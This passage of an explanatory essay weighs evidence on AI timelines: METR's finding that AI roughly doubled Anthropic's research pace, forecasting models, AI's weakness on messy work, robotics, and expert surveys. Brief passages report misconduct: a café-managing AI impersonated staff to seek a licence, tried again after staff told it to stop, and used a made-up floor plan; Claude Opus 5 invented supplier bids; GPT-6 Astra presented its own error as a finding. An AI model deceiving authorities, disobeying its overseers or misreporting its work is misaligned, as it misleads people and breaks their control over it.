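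The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where METR found progress 1.9 times as fast as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the 95% range, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster by comparison. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. However, scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

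METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. METR guessed that by October AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

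Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers where a removal mattered, but not what was missing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis behind that finding.

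### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic conceded that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. People have also become a bottleneck, because they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

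Claude does best when somebody else sets the goal. In one test, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

In a safety project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

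Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten is like the first set and the rest are like the second, the best model would beat the researcher on about 24% of decisions.

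Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader index in September. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says Anthropic built it from about 15,000 tasks, sampled from work records and internal messages. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did no kind of task entirely on its own. Claude also did the grading, which is a weakness of the index.

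### From faster coding to faster progress

Coding is only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't be sped up, even instant coding would only double that researcher's output. The eightfold rise in code suggests that the limit isn't this strict. Kwa (2026), an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, points out that if every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, the amount of code could at most have doubled. Researchers must be getting some value from extra code, for instance by running experiments they would once have skipped.

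Kwa used a standard economics formula that multiplies a researcher's output by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. With an eightfold increase and a share of one half, output rises to 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8 times its previous level. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. It changes more if AI writes longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Correcting for the middle of that range, and for AI helping less with the most important code, cuts Kwa's result to about 2. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

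Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked in the other direction. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She asked how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the company's overall progress:

1. AI speeds up progress in algorithms but not the growth of training compute, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
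3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the required speed-up is perhaps ten times.

Cotra already accounts for the scarcity of compute for experiments in her calculation, which is why she needs such a large number. She uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that researchers would think, read, type and do everything else ten times as fast, which would help far more than having ten times as many people.

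Kwa's estimate is much lower. Working backwards from 2.5 through Cotra's first two steps implies that algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range. Both estimates can be right, because Kwa's covers only help with coding between April and June, and the amount of code was rising quickly. But any reason to doubt that Anthropic's researchers were working close to ten times as fast in October is also a reason to doubt that AI had nearly doubled the company's progress.

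The direct evidence for a tenfold speed-up is weak. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In March, the median answer among 130 research staff had been four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even that very unlikely, if it meant that AI was as useful as everyone doing all their work four times as fast. A METR (2026) review in May found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

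People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Programmers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks these figures understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the programmers didn't submit some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The people who gain most from AI are becoming the hardest to study in experiments, so companies' surveys may remain the main evidence.

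Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later. If they exaggerated equally both times, the real speed-up was smaller than reported but still grew quickly.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model uses this feedback loop to forecast when AI will reach different levels of capability. For each point in time, it estimates how capable AI is, how much that speeds up research, and how much the faster research improves the next models. It divides the process into three stages.

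AI makes programmers faster until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. Faster coding allows more experiments, but the supply of compute limits how many more. In August, Lifland and colleagues added a simple way to estimate when AI will reach this milestone. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI had doubled the speed of coding, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder would arrive at a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Estimates from time horizons and from revenue gave similar dates.

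AI also gets better at research judgement, meaning choosing experiments and learning from them, so the company makes more progress with the same compute. The model tracks how AI's judgement compares with that of human researchers, from the middling to the best. An AI that can do the coding and matches the best researchers' judgement counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher.

In the takeoff stage, AI does the research without people and improves towards Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's judgement improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which is the same kind of threshold as *r* = 1. In August the group also began to count the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast.

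METR's assessment surprised the group. In November, Lifland and colleagues combined METR's twofold pace with its guess that 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches raising the twofold speed-up to the power of 0.8 (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

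When a model gives an observation such a low chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The observation is uncertain, since METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4, and the figure of 1.4 that includes other companies' models corresponds to 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. A forecaster who had trusted the model in August should therefore move the forecast earlier, but also suspect that the true figure is somewhat below 1.7. The group looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

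### Six routes to 2027 or 2028

Lifland and colleagues then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| What they extended | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement, improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The research speed-up gained with each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
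| Davidson's simple model of a takeoff | some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The later date in the first row allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The date in the fourth row is December if staff surveys are accurate, and July if all of the speed-up came within the past year. The date in the last row is later if the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

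The first three methods assume that automation won't speed up progress any further, so their dates may be too late. The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from Anthropic, and several depend on the same METR estimate or on the staff surveys. If Anthropic's progress was in fact 1.4 times as fast as before, several of these dates would all be too early. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can keep the loop accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute.

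The update's forecasters all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

The evidence supports the earlier milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, better than the later one, Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The first could arrive in 2027 if the recent pace continues. For the second to follow by the end of that year, AI would probably have to learn medicine, law, management and every other field within months. That would require a strong feedback loop, and skill at AI research would also have to lead quickly to skill at everything else.

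### How strong is the feedback?

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and that they may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

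If Naam's measure of strength works like *r*, his estimate implies an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, below the threshold of 1. Even at 0.2, if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips and efficiency doubled in six months, the next doubling would take eight years. The rough calculation from OpenAI's growth is less pessimistic, giving about 55% of the required strength if people and compute count equally.

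In September, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report six weeks later is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is runaway. The pace of progress can double even when *r* is well below 1, because automating part of the work adds a lot of research effort at once. The extra speed then fades as ideas get harder to find, unless more chips or further automation make up for it. The speedup keeps growing by itself only if *r* is above 1, but one year of faster progress looks much the same in both cases.

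Cotra and Naam agree that ideas get harder to find. Cotra thinks AI's help has been growing fast enough to more than offset this, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether the acceleration compounds should become clearer during 2027. If AI takes over more and more of the research at Anthropic while progress stays at about twice the old rate, Naam's view will look much stronger.

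### One company's evidence

Salvaggio objects to the kind of evidence as well as the amount. METR's public estimate relies on tests that a computer can mark, and reinforcement learning trains models for that kind of task, so improvement on them may not extend to the judgement that research requires. Salvaggio cites a study from the summer in which models worked on questions from human researchers' unpublished conference papers, and those researchers graded the results. The models could do the engineering, but they kept going when an approach had clearly failed. He also argues that many copies of the same model tend to converge on the same ideas, so using them for research could produce repetition instead of discovery.

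These are good reasons to doubt that today's models could run a laboratory by themselves, but weaker reasons to doubt the speed-up, because people at Anthropic still choose most of the research directions and can stop a bad line of work. The models' judgement has also improved on the narrow measure that exists, from 51% to 64% in five months. The study supports Salvaggio's view of where AI is now, but it can't show how long the weakness will last.

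Salvaggio also complains that the public has to take the central claim on trust. METR reported its findings about two weeks before Anthropic was due to start selling shares to the public, hoping for a company valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might pay more for a company whose product was speeding up its own development. Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, but METR was unpaid and kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR acknowledged that the redactions make readers rely on its judgement more than they should have to.

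The record doesn't suggest that Anthropic exaggerated this speedup to the public. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra judged that the company had already crossed that threshold.

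## What can today's AI still not do, and could that take decades to fix?

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from coding and other work that a computer can check. Office jobs mostly involve longer projects with vaguer goals, where people need to know a lot about the organisation and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. If AI stays bad at this work, AGI could be decades away even though models already beat people at programming and mathematics.

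80,000 Hours thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2035, but also sets out what it considers the strongest case for slower progress:

1. AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks and stays poor at long, vague ones. Nobody can mark those quickly, so reinforcement learning has little to work with, and few records show people doing them.
2. Such tasks make up a large part of most office jobs. Software engineers, for example, spend much of their time deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues.
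3. AI therefore remains a tool. Once it has automated the checkable work, its revenue stops growing, free models catch up with paid ones, and investors stop funding bigger training runs.

AI's weakness on vague tasks could take decades to fix if investors stop paying for researchers to try new methods. So far the money has kept coming. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026, though OpenAI's revenue has reportedly been flat since then.

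### Why small errors matter so much

An AI agent that books a hotel has to get tens of steps right. If every step has the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*<sup>n</sup>:

| Success per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

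Cutting an agent's error rate tenfold lets it complete tasks ten times as long. This helps explain why agents can look useless until shortly before they become useful. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, according to Wiblin, Karpathy had tried newer ones and felt they were shaking the whole profession. But the same arithmetic also explains why agents that handle a day's work can still fail at a job, since a project that takes months has thousands of steps.

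Agents can go back and fix their mistakes, so they don't have to get every step right the first time. A model that errs on 5% of steps but fixes four out of five of its mistakes does as well as one that errs on 1% and catches none. Programmers usually find out about a mistake quickly, when a program crashes or a test fails. A manager who hires the wrong person gets no such immediate signal. A model that errs equally often in both fields should therefore be able to complete much longer tasks in software than in management.

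Even on very easy questions, models are less dependable than their scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

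A drop of that size is no surprise, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions are also unusually hard for AI, because Kelly and colleagues built them from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so models would do better on an ordinary mix of easy questions. Still, anyone who wants to automate a task needs the model to get it right every time, and more testers now measure that. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, counts a task in its data-analysis test as solved only if the model succeeds on all five attempts.

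### From set tasks to whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval consists of realistic computer tasks written by experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including estate agent and financial adviser. When it was published in September 2025, graders preferred the best models' work to a professional's about 40% of the time. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, and people might be less impressed. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had also favoured the human work, so much of the improvement is probably real.

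GDPval tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test in which models have to work out more for themselves. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The model has to find the relevant information in nearly 2,000 files, which include over 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. The files often contradict one another. In June the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on just 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements.

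The 3% makes models look further from competence than they are. If a task has 20 independent requirements, a model with an 80% chance of meeting each one will produce perfect work about 1% of the time, and a model with a 97% chance will do so 54% of the time. A more informative result is that the stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that depended only on the instructions, but about 40% of those that depended on five or more files. Needing more context makes the work harder, but models also miss much of what the instructions alone require.

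In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models' attempts at Epoch AI's own work by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models met 65% of the requirements, while an employee's work would have to meet all of them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A beginner might set the limit too low, but an experienced researcher would be suspicious of the result. Hong and colleagues also dropped the task of making simple charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

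### Running a business

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model sets prices, orders stock, and deals with refunds, late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Models finished with around $1,000 in mid-2025 and around $10,000 a year later. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in August, in a run where it competed with other sellers and invented supplier bids. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

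The comparison is rough. The best strategy is a strange one, in which the player talks suppliers into almost giving their stock away and then sells only high-margin items such as family-sized crisps. Some newer models also earn less because their developers trained them to be more ethical. But according to Wiblin, the models also don't step back and work out how to maximise their profit, and that weakness would matter in a real business too.

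Andon Labs has also put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a real shop in San Francisco. By July the café's AI manager had hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating, using a floor plan it had made up. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after staff told it to stop, tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. In two months the café sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its AI manager handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning.

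The losses are weak evidence of what AI still can't do, because most new cafés fail under human owners and nobody ran a second café with the same budget and a human manager. The AI manager's conduct is better evidence, since it lied twice to the licensing authorities, which would get a person sacked. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) proposes turning the businesses' operating histories into repeatable tests that would give different models the same decisions.

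### Is the gap closing?

Models are getting better at messy work. The hedge-fund chief Ken Griffin said in January that AI's financial analysis began well and then turned to garbage. By May, agents at his firm were doing work in hours or days that had taken people with doctorates weeks or months. Wiblin says the business experiments have gone from catastrophic failure to "mere failure".

It is much harder to tell whether AI is improving as fast at messy work as at coding. No unit fits both, so a tenfold rise in vending profits can't be compared with a tenfold rise in the length of coding tasks. Many scores for messy work only rank models against one another. On the December leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September, leads Claude Opus 5, from July, by 158 points. On a chess-style scale, that means winning about 71% of comparisons, but it doesn't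 measure how much of either model's work a client would accept. Real businesses are even slower to learn from, because each one runs for months, depends partly on luck, and uses an AI model that is out of date by the end.

The answer could make the difference between years and decades. Naam put AI's 80% time horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes 9.7 doublings:

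| Doubling time on real work | Time to a working month |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years |
| 7 months | 6 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 19 years |

A delay of two decades therefore requires progress on real work to be six or seven times slower than METR's latest trend for software. That is possible, since Naam found slow growth inside OpenAI between June and October. But METR saw no such difference in the rate of progress between its tidier and messier tasks. The other possible cause of a long delay is that AGI depends on some ability that current methods hardly improve.

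### Learning on the job

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, meaning almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. An AI could meet that definition without being able to work with other people or do most actual jobs. Mollick finds the remaining weaknesses harder to describe than before, because they are no longer simple errors.

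The ability most often said to be missing from today's AI is *continual learning*. A model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. Over months in a job, a person learns which colleague to ask and which figures not to trust, but a model starts each new task with only its training and whatever notes it can read. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. He thinks AI can't learn most jobs without continual learning. According to 80,000 Hours, one reason AGI could come late is that continual learning may need a major breakthrough.

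Events in late 2025 count against the stronger versions of this view. Several of Patel's guests had said that agents couldn't do significant work until someone solved continual learning or made AI a hundred times more reliable. But larger models and more reinforcement learning were enough to make agents useful to programmers within two months, even though Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning in that time.

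Developers can also work around the problem by letting a model read more of its past work at once, having it keep notes, or retraining it every few months on records of what happened. Unlike human learning, retraining lets every copy of the model gain from what one copy experienced. These methods may be too crude for jobs that depend on years of unwritten knowledge. But METR's comparison of contractors with its own maintainers suggests that, in software at least, knowing the background makes about as much difference as a year of recent AI progress, which is far less than decades.

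Models also need enormous numbers of examples. A child has heard about 100 million words by the age of 13, while the language model Chinchilla trained on about 10,000 times as many. Once trained, however, models can pick up new things quickly within a single task, as their rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggest. Nobody has shown that a model can learn a whole trade this way and keep what it has learnt.

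### Original insight

Mathematics has provided the best test of whether language models can do more than recombine what people have already written, which sceptics have long doubted. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. The model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. Mathematicians said no person had got there first because most believed the conjecture was true, and because the proof was very tedious and used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics.

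Wiblin wasn't very impressed. In July he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, and said a sudden insight that changed how people saw a problem would impress him more. 80,000 Hours reports that in October AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of them decades old. Kelly and colleagues cite computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

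After those results, it is hard to argue that AI can't produce important new ideas. Skeptics have a better argument that this success may not carry over to other work, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. Somebody has already stated the problem exactly, a program can verify every step of a proof, and a thousand failed attempts do no harm. A company can't learn from its customers through repeated failure, because they would leave after the first few mistakes.

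Evidence from other fields is thinner. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, where researchers can also check much of the work by calculation. In Anthropic's test of research judgement, models seldom improved on decisions that people had made well. Originality seems to be a skill that machines develop quickly wherever feedback is good, rather than one they lack altogether. If so, the mathematics results remove one reason to expect a delay of decades, but they do not solve the problem of vague tasks.

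### Seeing

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. It attributed 53% to perception errors, such as missing a decisive clue or misjudging which way someone is facing, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Different models tended to fail for the same reason, so they probably share a gap in their training. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models before adding GPT-6 Astra, and 16% of its 2,876 questions were too hard for all eight.

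But models already beat people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly judged relations such as which object was closer 94% of the time, compared with 87% for people. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, it scored 86% and people scored 71%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only a rough one.

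AI has also improved quickly at games. Claude 3.7 was terrible at Pokémon in early 2025, and by autumn 2026 Claude Fable 5 had finished one of the games in 50 hours using only the images on the screen, around the human level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Perception is an obstacle for computer work and for robots, but nothing in this record suggests it will take decades to overcome.

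### Two arguments for decades

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made one of the best-known cases for slow progress in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). On the Dwarkesh Podcast that April, Erdil expected AI to be able to fully replace remote workers around 2045. Erdil argued that more compute had brought AI a few major new abilities, such as fluent language and reasoning, but that each had required a very large increase. AI still lacked several others, including the ability to act sensibly on its own for weeks, and compute could not keep growing at the same pace for long. Erdil also doubted that automated researchers could get around this limit, because they would need compute for their experiments.

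Erdil also cites Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Seeing, moving and coping with surprises feel easy to people because these abilities evolved over a very long time, while mathematics feels hard because it is new to us. AI's success at mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to doing ordinary jobs. The contrast between the Riemann hypothesis and the Stockholm café fits this well. Agents that can work on software for a day fit Erdil's timetable less well, since they took only a few more months of scaling.

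Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI agents. Its essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) argues that training across thousands of varied environments could teach agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, much as training on varied text did for language models. If that works, AI could gain some of the missing abilities well before 2045.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the delay will come mainly from the time people need to put AI to use. Better models come first, then products built on them, and then the slow changes in firms, laws and habits that make the products valuable. Electricity took about 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially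 where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect many people to move into supervising AI.

They later explained that "normal" didn't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if strong AGI were built and put to use, but disagreed about how soon that might happen.

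Their argument is a strong reason not to expect mass unemployment the year after AGI. It is weaker as a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because a system can meet LEAP's definition while most firms are still deciding whether to buy it. Programmers also adopted agents within months of finding them useful. Slow adoption delays AGI mainly if AI has to learn from real workplaces, as Reed argues, or if disappointing sales cut off investment.

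### From AGI to self-sufficient AI

Adoption matters much more for self-sufficient AI, which has to run its own power stations, mines and chip factories. 80,000 Hours describes robotics as advancing rapidly but still lagging behind AI's other abilities. An AGI could help by designing better robots and their control software. It could not speed up physical practice in the same way, but robots can share what they learn. Running day and night, 10,000 robots would gather 10,000 years of experience in a year.

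Building enough robots is also a problem. If keeping the AI population going takes 40 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and one robot working around the clock can replace four of them, the AIs would need ten million robots. Starting from 10,000 humanoids a year, manufacturers would reach that total in about ten years if production doubled annually, seven if it tripled, and four if it grew tenfold. Tenfold growth would be extraordinary, but carmakers already build tens of millions of vehicles a year and could convert some of their factories. This estimate doesn't account for robots wearing out or for the many jobs that fixed machinery could do better than a humanoid.

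Energy is probably an easier problem than chips at first, because robots could maintain existing power stations before they had to build new ones. A new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, and its machines depend on thousands of specialised parts and on skills that suppliers have seldom written down. Robots would have to take over that whole supply chain before the existing chips wore out.

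If robots become skilful enough soon after AGI arrives, these figures suggest a further five to ten years before AI could do without people. Cotra's forecast is faster. In January she thought it more likely than not that AI would be self-sufficient within ten years, including the time needed to reach AGI. Lee's estimate of 50 years makes sense if robot dexterity needs a separate breakthrough, or if owners automate only where it pays. Companies have little commercial reason to replace the last few thousand technicians who keep a chip factory running, and governments might forbid it.

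## What do experts and forecasters expect?

Cotra and Lee disagree by about forty years over when AI could do without people. Larger groups disagree even more about AGI and similar milestones, with median dates ranging from 2033 among people who work on AI safety to 2116 among AI researchers who answered one version of a question. Much of that range comes from who answered and how the question was phrased.

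### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, including the NeurIPS conference. They found email addresses for about 20,000 of these people and offered each $50 to take part. In total, 2,778 replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

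In 2016, 352 researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. The date had barely changed by 2022, when 738 researchers gave 2060, but it fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, fourteen months later. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys. The date for full automation of labour also fell, from 2164 to 2116.

The researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 such tasks, including folding laundry and writing a hit song. The expected dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Many of the tasks were already expected within a few years, so their dates could not move as far. But if the researchers had based their HLMI forecasts on the abilities HLMI requires, the dates for more of those abilities should have moved earlier too, so much of the 13-year drop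 may reflect a change of mood.

A low response rate could distort the results. In a comment on Grace's summary of the findings, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Grace replied in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of people who answered one question reached the end. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

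Most of Grace's checks concern answers about human extinction, so they don't show whether the dates are representative. One known bias makes the dates slightly too late. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, but were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply. If they made up 40% of the people invited, correcting for this would make the date less than a year earlier.

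### Seventy years between two versions of one question

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for full automation is 69 years later than the one for HLMI, although machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so a difference between the groups can't explain the gap.

AI Impacts also asked each question in two formats. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years. (The longest period differs because of an old mistake that AI Impacts kept so that the surveys would stay comparable.) Adamczewski lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

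| What respondents gave | HLMI (every task) | Full automation (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

People asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) typically said in 20 years. People asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%. When the question used the second format and asked about an almost identical event, the median answer was a 10% chance within 50 years.

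Nobody knows which question format gives better forecasts. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving suggests that such a year exists, whereas a sceptic asked for the chance within ten years can answer zero. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight. Answers to the first format alone put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and answers to the second alone put it 34 years away.

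Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between tasks and occupations, without choosing one. One is that respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. That can't explain much of the gap. Under the original method, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. If the assumption explained the whole difference, researchers would have to believe there was a more than 60% chance of a disaster halting AI research by then.

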